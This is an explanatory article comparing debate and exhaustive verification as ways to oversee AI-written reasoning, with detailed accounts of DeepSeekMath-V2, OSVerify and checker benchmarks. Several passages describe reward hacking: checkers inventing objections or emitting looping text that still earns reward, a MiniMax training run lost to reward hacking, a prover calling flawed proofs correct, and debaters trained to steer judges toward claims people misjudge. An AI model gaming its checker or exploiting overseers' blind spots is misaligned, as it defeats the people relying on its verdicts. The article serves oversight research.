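# Debate and exhaustive verification as ways to oversee AI reasoning

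## The two methods and what each asks of a human overseer

Scalable oversight is AI safety research into how a weaker overseer can reliably judge the work of a more capable AI. The work considered here is reasoning, mainly mathematical proofs but also data analyses, computer code and arguments about whether a system is safe. It may run to hundreds of pages or depend on knowledge the overseer lacks. Researchers have two main ways to get a trustworthy verdict on it. In debate, a second AI attacks the reasoning and a judge settles the disputed point. In exhaustive verification, a model trained or prompted to find errors examines the complete argument. Developers can use the verdict to decide whether to rely on the work. They can also use it as a reward in training, where a mistaken verdict does more lasting damage because the model learns from it.

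### Why correct answers are not enough

The easiest way to grade reasoning is to check only the final answer. Many mathematics problems have numerical answers, which a program can compare with the correct ones. *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this check misses flawed reasoning. Mathematics graduate students examined the reasoning in competition solutions from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained on final-answer rewards. On 146 problems with a definite answer, the models got 80.1% right, but the students found the reasoning sound in only 39.7%, so about half of the 117 correct answers rested on a valid argument. On problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the models gave 13 correct answers but no sound solutions.

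Both models date from early 2025, and current ones are far stronger. But the incentive has not changed, because a reward based on the final answer gives the same score to a correct guess as to a proof. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, a 2025 paper on such failures, describes a model that sets up a wrong equation, solves it to get x = −827, and then writes the correct answer, x = 73, in the next step.

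Research problems often have no answer to compare, so someone has to read the argument, and the errors can be hard to see. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) describes proofs that read fluently but depend on a handful of unjustified claims. There is also a lot to read. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) call the release industrial pollution. They argue that a theorem becomes accepted knowledge only after people have read, criticized and absorbed it, and that the supply of human attention is fixed. One can accept their point about attention without calling the release pollution. If an expert needed 20 hours per manuscript, reading all 722 would take over 14,000 hours, or roughly eight years of full-time work.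 Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) is part of a series by mathematicians that starts from the premise that AI has made papers easy to produce, while refereeing them still takes a lot of work.

### Debate, checking and the two ways to be wrong

In a debate, one AI defends a claim, a second AI acts as critic and looks for flaws in it, and a judge decides who wins. The judge can be a person or a weaker model. The judge does not read the whole argument, because the critic's job is to point out where it fails.

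Exhaustive verification uses a checker (papers often say "verifier") rather than an opponent. The checker reads every part of a complete written argument, whether or not anyone disputes that part, and reports the errors it finds. Checkers also report errors that do not exist, so some systems add meta-verification, a further check on whether the reported errors are real and serious.

Either method should have two properties, completeness and soundness. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) defines them for debate. Completeness means that if the claim is correct, an honest defender can always win, whatever the critic does. Soundness means that if the claim is incorrect, an honest critic wins with overwhelming probability, whatever the defender does. For a checker, completeness means accepting valid arguments, and soundness means rejecting flawed ones. Rejecting a valid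 argument is a failure of completeness, called a false rejection. Accepting a flawed one is a failure of soundness, called a false acceptance.

Neither property is very useful alone, since a checker that rejects everything is perfectly sound. Which error matters more depends on the use. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) is aimed at scientific discovery, where valid solutions are rare and rejecting one may lose a discovery. Its method first caps the rate of false rejections, then tries to filter out as many bad candidates as possible. In safety work, false acceptances matter more. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns that AI-written research could produce a convincing but wrong safety assessment, leading a developer to release a dangerous system. Later readers might never notice this false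 acceptance.

### A claim with 10,000 parts

A decomposition tree splits a claim into subclaims repeatedly until a person can judge the pieces directly. If each claim splits into 10 subclaims at each of four levels, the tree has 10,000 claims at the bottom. (With q subclaims per claim and d levels, the count is q<sup>d</sup>.) Suppose the main claim needs all of these to be true, and a person can judge each one in two minutes. Judging them all would take about 333 hours, or more than eight working weeks.

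In a debate, the defender states the first 10 subclaims and the critic picks one that it says is false. The defender splits that one into 10 and the critic picks again. After four choices, they reach a single bottom claim, which the judge spends two minutes checking. If it is false, the critic wins. The judge must also be satisfied that the 10 subclaims in each split establish the claim above them. One path contains only four splits, compared with 1,111 in the full tree.

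All of this saving depends on the critic knowing which branch is wrong. Suppose exactly one claim at the bottom is false. A critic that picks the right branch nine times in ten at each level finds it in about 66% of debates. A critic that picks correctly half the time finds it in 6%, and one that guesses at random finds it once in 10,000 debates. Even after 10,000 debates along random paths, which take the judge the full 333 hours, there is still a 37% chance that the judge has never seen the flaw. The hard cases for debate are of this kind, including obfuscated arguments, which are known to contain a flaw that neither side can locate with reasonable effort.

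A checker examines all 10,000 claims, so it doesn't have to guess where the flaw is. But small error rates add up over a long argument. If the checker wrongly flags one sound claim in 100, it will raise about 100 false alarms on a valid argument. If it misses one false claim in 10, a single flaw will get through 10% of the time. Rereading reduces the misses only to the extent that they are random, because a checker that doesn't understand a certain kind of step will pass flawed steps of that kind on every reading.

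### Three costs

The example involves three different resources, which papers on the subject do not always distinguish. The first is human queries, the number of questions put to human judgment. Theorists model that judgment as an "oracle", a function that one can query but not inspect. The second is checker compute, which is used to read the argument. The third is the compute that the AIs use to argue, including their search for flaws.

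| Way of checking the 10,000-part claim | Human queries | Checker compute | Compute spent arguing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person reads everything | 10,000 | None | None |
| Exhaustive verification | About 100 alarms to dismiss, if the checker wrongly flags 1 sound claim in 100 and a person reviews each alarm | 10,000 claims, times the number of readings | None |
| One debate | 1, plus four splits to approve | None | 40 subclaims stated, plus whatever the critic needs to find the flaw |

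The table doesn't include the work of writing the argument. Exhaustive verification requires writing out all 10,000 bottom claims, while the defender in a debate writes out only the branches that the critic picks.

A method can require little on one of these counts and a great deal on another. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts only what the judge reads. In one of its protocols, the defender writes down the result of every elementary operation in a computation, and the critic either accepts or points to one operation that is wrong. The judge reads the critic's pointer, the claimed result and its two inputs, which total log₂(s) + 3 bits for a computation of size s. With a million operations, the judge reads about 23 bits while the defender writes a million. The bound covers only the judge's effort, and the model treats the debaters as all-powerful.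 Reading a bit also takes much less effort than judging whether, say, a lemma applies.

Exhaustive verification also requires human work, because experts still have to review the candidates that pass. If one in 100 candidate solutions to a research problem is valid, and a checker rejects 80% of the invalid ones and 5% of the valid ones, the formula from Nie and colleagues implies that experts read about 22 candidates for each valid solution they find, compared with 100 without the checker.

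### The 2018 debate proposal

*AI safety via debate*, a 2018 OpenAI paper by Irving, Christiano and Amodei, introduced debate as a safety method. Two AIs each answer a question, then take turns making short statements until a human decides which of them said the most true and useful things. The game is zero-sum. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on vacation. One AI says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first argues that the traveler's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. The debate follows this one line of argument instead of listing every consideration about beaches and weather. If both sides play well, the outcome is evidence about all the lines of argument they did not take. Similarly, an amateur can learn which of two Go professionals is stronger by watching one game to the end, without understanding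 the moves.

The proposal stands or falls with one claim, which the paper states outright: "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." The authors regard it as an empirical matter. What they could prove is a result about an idealized version, with the human replaced by a fast algorithm H that reads a question q and the debaters' statements and answers yes or no. "Fast" means that its running time grows no quicker than some fixed power of the question's length. The defender wins if

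∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1,

that is, if there is an opening statement such that, for every reply, there is a further statement, and so on, after which H says yes. With one statement and no opponent, the judge can settle the problems in the class NP, those whose solutions are quick to check. With a debate whose length may grow with the question, the judge can settle everything in PSPACE. This class contains every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however astronomically long it takes, and complexity theorists believe it to be far larger than NP.

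Their example of counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge gets that far. The defender states how many primes there are below some enormous number, and how many of them are in the lower half of the range. If the total is false, the count for at least one half is also false, and the critic says which. The defender then splits that half in the same way, and the process repeats. For a range of about 10<sup>30</sup> numbers, roughly 100 halvings reduce it to a single number, and the judge only has to check some additions and test whether that number is prime.

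The weak point is that the defender must know the exact count to play honestly, and the critic must know which half is wrong, but there may be no feasible way for either to find out. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the debaters have unlimited computing power. The paper presents these results as analogies and states that real machine learning is not expected to reach all of PSPACE. Much of the later theoretical work examines which results still hold when the debaters are as limited as real AIs.

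"AI Safety via Debate" reports one small experiment, in which a classifier had to recognize a handwritten digit from six pixels. With random pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest program and a lying one took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, each arguing for a digit fixed in advance, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. Neither program could lie about a pixel, which makes the setting much easier for the honest side than an argument in words.

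### Where checkers come from

Exhaustive verification grew out of work on mathematical problem solving. At DeepMind, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared training on final answers with training on individual steps in grade-school problems. Both methods gave similar rates of wrong answers. But among solutions with the right answer, the best model that learned directly from final answers made a reasoning error in 12.4%, against 3.8% for the best model trained on steps. At OpenAI, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, moved to harder problems and paid people to label 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. A model trained on those labels was clearly better at picking out correct solutions than one trained on final answers. Labels on that scale are expensive, so later work such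 as *ScalePRM* (2025) has models produce them by checking each step several times. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) extended the approach to full proofs, using a trained checker in place of final-answer rewards. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) raises the standing objection that a learned checker is itself a model, which another model can learn to game. This is reward hacking, earning reward by exploiting mistakes in the judge or scoring rule instead of doing the task.

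### What a biased judge does to both

Geoffrey Irving, first author of the 2018 paper, has described debate in a way that brings it close to exhaustive verification. In a comment on a later protocol, Irving calls debate a method for "accelerated evaluation of large computations". One could in principle carry out the full computation by taking every branch, instead of letting the debaters choose one. Whether debate is safe then depends on whether the full computation would give a safe answer, even with small errors in it, and whether training for debate produces that answer.

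In the 10,000-part example, the full computation is a person judging every bottom claim, which would take 333 hours. Debate is a shortcut to the verdict that person would have reached, so if that verdict would have been wrong, even a perfect debate reproduces the mistake in two minutes. Exhaustive verification instead uses a machine to read every line, but a checker trained on human grades also learns to miss the kinds of error the graders missed, and it misses them throughout the reasoning. Proof assistants, which check formal proofs mechanically, avoid this problem, but only for claims that people can state formally.

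Human errors do more harm when they are systematic than when they are random. Suppose that people misjudge 2% of the bottom claims, or 200 claims. If the mistakes are random, asking three people and taking the majority cuts the number to about 12. If everyone finds the same false statements plausible, all three people make the same mistakes and the 200 errors remain. Debate can make these errors matter more than the 2% rate suggests. A random spot check would hit a misjudged claim one time in 50, but debaters trained to win have an incentive to find those claims and steer toward them. A dishonest defender can word a false subclaim so that people accept it, and a dishonest critic can lead the judge to a true subclaim that people reject.

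In 2018, Irving and colleagues listed "belief bias", the tendency to judge an argument by what one already believes rather than by its logic, among their reasons to worry. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, along with answers from GPT-4 that the participants knew to be right most of the time. After about 20 minutes of online research per question, participants had become more confident in the AI's answer, even where it was wrong. One wrote that the AI must be correct because nothing had turned up to contradict it. Their final accuracy, 73% to 74%, was no better than the model's 75%. These were laypeople without an opposing AI to point out what they had missed, so the result does not count directly against debate. It does show that giving non-experts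 more time to check is a poor way to correct their trust in the system they are checking.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate training, and "good human input" is among their key assumptions. They limit their case to technical research questions and exclude value judgments, partly because they expect less systematic bias on technical questions. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, tries to weaken the assumption by supposing that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, without knowing which, and letting the critic overwrite the judge's answers on any set of questions up to that size. A defender with unlimited computing power then wins only with an argument that holds up whichever such set the critic overwrites.

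The difficulty is deciding which questions ε is a fraction of. People may be right on 99% of the questions they ordinarily meet, but trained debaters may bring them questions almost entirely from the other 1%. Irving raises this problem and does not claim to have solved it. In the comments on the post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε when many of the questions have no known answer. Irving offered two partial answers. One is to assign larger teams with more expertise to some questions and see how often the verdict changes. The other is to raise ε until the system stops making progress on its task and then lower it a little, so the safety margin depends on how large an ε the system can tolerate and still make progress.

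## DeepSeekMath-V2: a trained checker reads the whole proof many times

DeepSeekMath-V2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in November 2025, is a language model that writes proofs in ordinary mathematical prose and also checks them. It is a fairly pure example of exhaustive verification. Human experts grade some proofs at the start, and after that the method relies mostly on computing power instead of human attention. A model reads every line of a proof up to 64 times.

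### Training the checker

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, DeepSeek's researchers started their training data with 17,503 problems from the Art of Problem Solving website, giving priority to olympiad and team-selection problems that ask for a proof. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote candidate proofs. These tended to be short and full of errors, so the researchers had the model revise them over several rounds. Mathematical experts then scored a random sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or missing details got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or a serious gap got 0. Citing a theorem from a paper did not count unless the solution also proved the theorem.

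The checker receives the problem and the proof but no model solution, because an open problem would not have one. It writes a report on the issues it finds and ends with a score, s′. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and shifts toward the ones that earn more reward. The reward was

R = R<sub>format</sub> × (1 − |s′ − s|),

where s is the expert's score and R<sub>format</sub> is 1 if the report follows the required layout and 0 otherwise. If the expert gave a proof 0, a checker that answers 0 earns the full reward of 1, one that answers 0.5 earns half, and one that answers 1 earns nothing.

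### The right score for the wrong reason

This formula ignores whether the errors described in the report are real. Suppose a proof by induction fails because it has no base case. A checker that instead objects to a correct inequality and gives the proof 0 still earns full reward. It could learn to recognize bad proofs by their style and invent an objection to match the score. This matters because DeepSeek's system uses the reports to repair proofs, and an invented error doesn't show what needs fixing.

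Yang, Wang and colleagues found a cruder version of the problem in *ProofVerifier* (2026), where they too rewarded checkers only for the verdict. Some reports were full of repeated phrases and looping text but earned reward because they happened to end with the right verdict. Once such reports became visible, training often collapsed within 5 to 10 steps unless the researchers filtered them out.

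DeepSeek's answer was meta-verification. Experts graded a set of the checker's reports on the same three-point scale, according to whether the errors were real and justified the score. The researchers trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those grades, and multiplied its verdict into the checker's reward:

R = R<sub>format</sub> × (1 − |s′ − s|) × R<sub>meta</sub>.

In the induction example, if the meta-verifier identifies the objection as invented, it gives R<sub>meta</sub> = 0, which makes the checker's whole reward zero. On held-out proofs, the average quality of the checker's reports, as measured by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the checker's proof scores stayed as accurate as before. But training had rewarded the checker for high marks from that same meta-verifier, so some of the rise may come from the checker adapting to the meta-verifier's grading.

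Better evidence comes from *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which trained one checker on verdicts alone and another on verdicts and reasons. The grader compared each report with an expert's written analysis of the same proof, so a plausible but invented reason was less likely to pass. On 94 held-out proofs, the first checker rejected 67.3% of the flawed ones and the second rejected 72.1%, while their results on valid proofs were almost the same. Rewarding good reasons therefore seems to improve detection too, though in a sample this small the difference is only a few proofs.

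### Labels without people

The researchers used the checker's scores as the reward for training a model to write proofs. When asked to write a proof and assess it in one go, this prover tended to call the proof correct even where the separate checker easily found flaws. So the researchers based 76% of the reward on the proof and 24% on the self-assessment. The self-assessment had to match the checker's score and pass the meta-verifier's check. A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment receives a reward of 1. A worthless proof receives 0.24 if the prover accurately describes its flaws, and 0 if the prover presents it as correct.

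As the prover improved, its errors became subtler and grading its proofs by hand took longer, so the researchers automated the grading. The checker reads each new proof n times. Whenever it reports a problem, the meta-verifier examines the report m times, and a majority of those examinations must confirm it. If at least k confirmed reports give the proof the lowest score it received in any reading, that score becomes the label. If no reading leads to a confirmed problem, the label is 1. The researchers discard any other proof or send it to an expert. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human grading entirely. The researchers report that the labels agreed well with expert judgment but give no figure.

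A label of 1 therefore means only that the checker found no flaw. If a proof contains a kind of flaw the checker cannot detect, the procedure labels the proof correct and trains the next checker on that label.

How often this happens at DeepSeek is unknown, but Yang and colleagues checked a similar shortcut against human judgment. They kept only proofs on which five readings by three models from different companies all agreed. People then audited the labels in batches, each containing proofs from one combination of problem source, prompting method and proof-writing model. A batch had to reach 75%, then 80%, then 90% agreement with human judgment in successive rounds. Of 30 batches, 12 failed, and the 18 that passed averaged 94.3% agreement. Unanimous model verdicts were thus unreliable on whole categories of proof, and a human audit was needed to identify those categories. DeepSeek's procedure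 has a meta-verification step that this one lacked, but the step applies only to flaws reported in at least one reading.

### The search

For the hardest problems, DeepSeekMath-V2 starts with 64 proofs and reads each one 64 times. It keeps the 64 proofs with the best average scores and pairs each with eight of the reports from its readings, preferring reports that found a problem. It writes a revised proof from each pair, for 512 new proofs per round. The search runs for up to 16 rounds and stops early if a proof passes all 64 readings. The same model writes and reads all the proofs.

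If every revised proof also gets 64 readings, a full run produces about 8,300 proofs and 530,000 readings for one problem. This uses an enormous amount of checker compute but no human queries until someone looks at the final proof.

### Results and who graded them

DeepSeek had mathematical experts grade the final contest proofs. Its own experts graded the proofs for IMO-ProofBench, Google DeepMind's set of 60 olympiad-style problems, following the benchmark's guidelines. The IMO-ProofBench percentages come from The Decoder's *DeepseekMath-V2 is Deepseek's latest attempt to pop the US AI bubble*.

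| Test | Result | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025 | 5 of 6 problems, 83.3% of the points | Experts, for DeepSeek |
| China Mathematical Olympiad (CMO) 2024 | 4 of 6 problems and part of another, 73.8% | Experts, for DeepSeek |
| Putnam 2024 (US undergraduates) | 11 of 12 problems and minor errors in the last, 118/120 | Experts, for DeepSeek |
| IMO-ProofBench, basic half | 99% | DeepSeek's experts |
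| IMO-ProofBench, advanced half | 61.9%, against 65.7% for Google's Gemini Deep Think | DeepSeek's experts |
| 91 in-house problems | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subject areas | The DeepSeekMath-V2 checker |

The best human score on that Putnam was 90. The contest results also reflect well on the checker, even though the sample is small and the company arranged its own grading. The model fully solved 20 of the 24 contest problems, and those 20 proofs had passed all 64 readings. On the other four, it typically identified the real faults in its own proofs. The in-house comparison is much weaker evidence, because the same checker that had rewarded the prover during training did the grading, and any flaw it missed would have counted in the prover's favor.

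Olympiad problems have since become a much weaker test. *MaxProof* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 35 of 42 points on IMO 2025, the same as DeepSeekMath-V2, and 36 of 42 on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. It used MiniMax-M3, a model from another Chinese company, in a similar but smaller search, typically with 32 initial proofs and four readings of each. In a blog post also titled *MaxProof*, MiniMax credits DeepSeek with one of the first open demonstrations that a checker of this kind can support stable training. However, MiniMax's engineers did not trust their own model to supply the reward. An earlier run with a single checker had ended in reward hacking, so they used outside models and took the lowest of three scores. Their search stops early only when at least two proofs pass every reading, since one perfect score might be a false acceptance.

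In July 2026, dots-note-3.0, a model from the social media company RedNote, scored 42 out of 42 at the IMO, as Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. DataNorth's *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview* (2026) reports that the score was officially certified and that a version of the model earned it inside a system that generated proofs recursively and used tools to evaluate and improve them. *Наздогнав людей* (2026), from the Ukrainian site InternetUA, reports that Huawei also announced a perfect score and that four more systems got full marks in an investor's unofficial test.

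### The arithmetic of repeated readings

If one reading catches a flaw with probability q, and the readings are independent, then N readings all miss it with probability (1 − q)<sup>N</sup>. For a flaw that a single reading catches one time in 10, 64 readings all miss it about 0.1% of the time. The method is appealing because rereading alone can make a mediocre checker excellent. But for a flaw that a reading catches one time in 100, all 64 miss it 53% of the time, and reducing that to 0.1% would take nearly 700 readings. If q is zero, no number of readings will help.

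Requiring a proof to pass all 64 readings also rejects valid proofs. If a valid proof draws a false alarm in 2% of readings, it passes all 64 only 27% of the time. This matters less when searching for a proof, because the search can produce several valid versions. With five, each with an independent 27% chance, at least one passes about 80% of the time. But someone who wants a verdict on one particular valid proof would see it rejected 73% of the time.

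However, searching makes false acceptance more likely. Suppose a full run produced 8,256 flawed proofs, each with a flaw that each reading has a 1 in 10 chance of catching. About 10 of them would pass all 64 readings, and the search stops at the first one that does. The revisions add to the problem because they fix only the errors that the checker reports.

All of these figures assume independent readings, and results from Kong and colleagues provide a way to test that assumption. Their final checker accepts a proof only if it passes all eight readings. A single reading rejected 77.0% of flawed proofs. If every flawed proof had the same 23% chance of passing each reading, independently, fewer than one in 100,000 would pass all eight, but 15% did. The share of valid proofs accepted should have fallen from 81.4% to 19%, but it fell only to 79.4%. Evidently, the checker makes most of its mistakes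 of either kind on the same proofs at every reading. Requiring all eight readings to agree therefore rejects fewer valid proofs than the independence calculation predicts, but it also catches far fewer flawed ones.

### How checkers do on outside tests

VerifierBench, the part of AdvancedMathBench that tests checkers, contains 888 model-written proofs at the level of undergraduate courses and doctoral qualifying exams. Experts wrote a full analysis of each proof and located the first fatal error in the flawed ones. A model gets credit for rejecting a flawed proof only if its reasons match the expert's. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the success rates on valid and flawed proofs, so a model cannot do well by accepting everything.

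DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a later model from the same company, had the best score, 65.1. It accepted 78.1% of the valid proofs and rejected 55.8% of the flawed ones for the right reasons. It rejected 70.6% of the flawed proofs if explanations are ignored, so about a fifth of these rejections came with a wrong or incomplete explanation. Meta-verification was supposed to solve this problem, which is still present in a strong 2026 model.

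Several models were far too lenient. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of valid proofs but also 62% of flawed ones. GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them for trivial matters such as conventional omissions or choice of notation, and accepted 112 flawed ones. In 99 of those 112, the flaw was a gap or mistake in the reasoning or an incomplete argument. Kong and colleagues think that catching such errors requires a view of the whole argument, and that checking each line for local validity is not enough.

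These numbers overstate the error rate on ordinary proofs, because the researchers kept proofs on which a smaller model's repeated readings disagreed and dropped the easy ones. They also scored single readings and did not test DeepSeekMath-V2. But overseers would most need a checker for the hard cases, and the eight-reading experiment suggests that rereading fixes only some of them.

Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, studied what a checker learns from this kind of training. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model on about 3,000 human-graded proofs, rewarding it for correct verdicts. On a separate set of olympiad proofs, its precision (the share of accepted proofs that were valid) rose from 23% to 54%. They then tested it on solutions to hard problems with numerical answers. Half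 of these solutions ended in the right number. Precision went from 60.4% to 62.6%, a change within the noise, while the share of right-answer solutions that the model accepted fell from 67% to 17%.

The training made the checker much stricter but not noticeably better at telling right solutions from wrong ones on these problems. More than a third of the solutions it still accepted had a wrong final answer. Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that it had learned to recognize surface signs of a bad proof, such as missing justifications. Their data made this easy, since a rule that rejected every solution to a problem containing the word "triangle", and accepted others only if they contained a line of three hyphens, was right 65% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1. The experiment shows that better agreement with expert graders is weak evidence that a checker has become better at mathematics. It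 used a small model and no meta-verification, so it does not refute DeepSeek's method.

The same researchers tried a stronger checker on a weaker prover. They had GPT-5 judge 48 incorrect proofs of two hard olympiad problems, and it accepted seven. Neither a majority vote over five readings nor a reference solution in the prompt fixed this. In their tests on choosing the best of several proofs, the benefit of more readings leveled off at 32.

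By contrast, *QED* (2026), which describes an open-source system that attempts open research problems, reports using GPT-5.5 to check 214 candidate proofs from 18 projects. GPT-5.5 accepted 17, and experts in the relevant fields agreed with all 17. A checker can evidently be sound enough to be useful at research level if it rejects 92% of the proofs it checks. With only 17 acceptances, however, a true error rate as high as 16% among accepted proofs would still produce no errors one time in 20. The result also doesn't show how many of the 197 rejected proofs were valid.

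### Is a checked report already a debate?

Li and colleagues call DeepSeek's training "debate-like", since one model criticizes a proof and another criticizes the criticism. The comparison partly fits, as the proof is the opening claim, the checker's report is the objection, and the meta-verifier judges the objection. DeepSeek's researchers also rely on the premise behind debate, that judging an alleged error is easier than finding one. Their experts acted as debate judges when they graded the checker's reports.

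The comparison with debate fails when the checker reports no problems. In the automatic labelling, the meta-verifier examines only readings that allege a problem, so it can reject a false alarm, but nothing challenges a clean report on a flawed proof. Meta-verification therefore does more for completeness than for soundness. In a debate, a critic that stays silent about a flaw loses, but under DeepSeek's reward a checker can score higher by missing the flaw. If all the labelling readings miss a fatal flaw, the proof gets a label of 1, and a checker that later finds the flaw and correctly answers 0 earns 1 − |0 − 1| = 0.

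Debate would also give the judge less to read. DeepSeek's meta-verifier receives the problem, the whole proof and the verifier's report, then gives a verdict, whereas a debate would narrow the dispute to a single step for the judge to check. This difference hardly matters for a contest proof of a few pages, but it would for an argument with 10,000 parts.

A developer could close the gap with little extra work by training a separate critic on proofs that have passed all 64 readings and rewarding it only for flaws that a human expert confirms. Each question to the expert would then concern a single alleged error.

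## OSVerify: searching every part of a proof and confirming each suspected error

Nie and colleagues at Stanford built OSVerify, released in October 2026, for research problems on which AI produces more candidate solutions than experts can read. One model call searches the proof for anything that might be wrong, and a separate call decides whether a particular suspected error is real and serious. DeepSeek's checker, by contrast, looks for errors and grades the proof in the same reading. OSVerify doesn't use a reference solution or a formal proof checker.

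### Splitting and searching

A model divides the solution into two consecutive parts, then divides each part again, until it reaches a set depth or judges a part too small to split. OSVerify keeps the pieces from every level, including the whole solution, so splitting to depth D gives at most 2<sup>D+1</sup> − 1 pieces, or 31 at depth four.

For each piece, a model called the error proposer receives the problem, the full solution and the piece to check. It needs the full solution because a piece read alone can seem to lack an assumption that was stated pages earlier. Searching large pieces tends to reveal problems of strategy, such as a missing case, while searching small ones tends to reveal faulty steps. The proposer must quote the text it objects to, explain why it is wrong and show how the error affects the conclusion. It is instructed to lean toward reporting an error when an important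 step lacks a justification.

Most of the experiments stop at depth two, where the solution is split into quarters. On 200 solutions to olympiad-style problems, this led to about six searches and between three and four suspected errors per solution. Quarters are small enough when the solution is a few pages long, but in an argument with 10,000 parts, each quarter would contain 2,500. Splitting until every part stood alone would take at least 14 levels and produce 19,999 pieces, and the proposer would receive the entire argument again with each piece.

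### Confirming each error

A second model, the validator, sees the problem, the full solution and one suspected error. It labels the error "not real", "minor" or "substantial", where a substantial error is a reason to reject the solution. The validator is told that wrongly failing a solution is worse than missing an error, while the proposer's instructions lean the other way. If the suspected error is based on a counterexample, the validator must check that the counterexample satisfies every assumption of the claim it is meant to refute.

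OSVerify runs the validator 16 times on each suspected error and counts the "substantial" votes. The solution's score is the highest count among its suspected errors, and the system rejects the solution if that score reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 12, a solution whose three suspected errors get 3, 5 and 13 votes is rejected because of the third.

The validator is needed because models that look hard for errors also report many that don't exist. In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025), a benchmark of errors in scientific papers, the best model found 21.1% of the known errors, and only 6.1% of its reports were correct. Newer models do far better but still raise false alarms. An AI judge in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) flagged 29 errors in AI-written proofs of propositions from Euclid, and experts confirmed 26. The other three proofs were correct, but the judge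 had flagged them for omitting a case that was in a longer published proof and that the problem didn't require. Kong and colleagues describe a checker that rejected a proof for building a standard object from closed intervals instead of open ones, although both give the same object.

DeepSeek's meta-verification serves a similar purpose but judges a report on the whole proof, whereas OSVerify judges one suspected error at a time. Because one confirmed error is enough to reject a proof, the validator must be more accurate when it receives more false alarms. If its mistakes are independent and each valid solution draws three false alarms, then to reject no more than 5% of valid solutions, it can confirm at most about 1.7% of the false alarms. For a long argument that draws 100 false alarms, the limit is about 0.05%.

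### Losing few valid solutions

Nie and colleagues write their cap on false rejections as a rule borrowed from statistical testing:

maximize P(reject | invalid), subject to P(reject | valid) ≤ τ.

τ is the largest share of valid solutions the user is willing to reject. If τ is 5%, the user picks the vote threshold that rejects the most invalid solutions while rejecting at most 5% of the valid ones.

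In the main experiments, the researchers chose the threshold on the same solutions they tested, which inflates every method's results. They also ran a fairer test, setting the threshold on 100 other valid solutions from the Putnam competition. With a target of wrongly rejecting 5% of valid solutions, OSVerify rejected 45 of 58 invalid solutions and 2 of 50 valid ones. The baseline of voting on whole solutions rejected none of the 58, because some valid solutions in the threshold-setting group had received unanimous votes to reject. Overseers would have trouble using this procedure on research-level work because it requires similar solutions already known to be valid.

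### What more compute buys

The voting baseline asks a model to judge the whole solution many times and counts the votes to reject. Adding more votes soon stops improving its results. With OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b and a 5% cap on false rejections, the share of invalid Putnam solutions rejected went from 41.4% with 16 votes to 39.7% with 64. On FirstProof-Eval, a set of solutions to 20 research problems posed by mathematicians, the share stayed at 35.6%.

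As with DeepSeek's repeated readings, more votes do not correct mistakes that the model makes consistently. If the model rejects a valid proof 60% of the time and a flawed one 40% of the time, a thousand votes will estimate those rates precisely, but no threshold will reject the flawed proof and pass the valid one.

On FirstProof-Eval, gpt-oss-120b had an AUROC of 0.68 when judging whole solutions and 0.90 when judging specific suspected errors. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen item that deserves rejection gets a higher score than a randomly chosen item that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Nie and colleagues' two results are not quite comparable, because people labeled the solutions while a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, labeled the errors. The 0.90 also doesn't reflect errors that the proposer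 never found.

The results for complete solutions do include those missed errors. The researchers chose a weak model to simulate cases where the problem is too hard for the checker. They also trained a version of the validator on 1,687 suspected errors, rewarding it for distinguishing substantial errors from the rest.

| Test | Solutions (invalid / valid) | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify with trained validator |
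|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 (undergraduate competition) | 58 / 50 | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify (olympiad-style) | 163 / 37 | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| FirstProof-Eval (research) | 59 / 35 | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

The percentages are the shares of invalid solutions that gpt-oss-120b rejected with 16 votes, while wrongly rejecting no more than 5% of valid ones. The samples are small. FirstProof-Eval has 35 valid solutions, so the 5% cap allows at most one false rejection.

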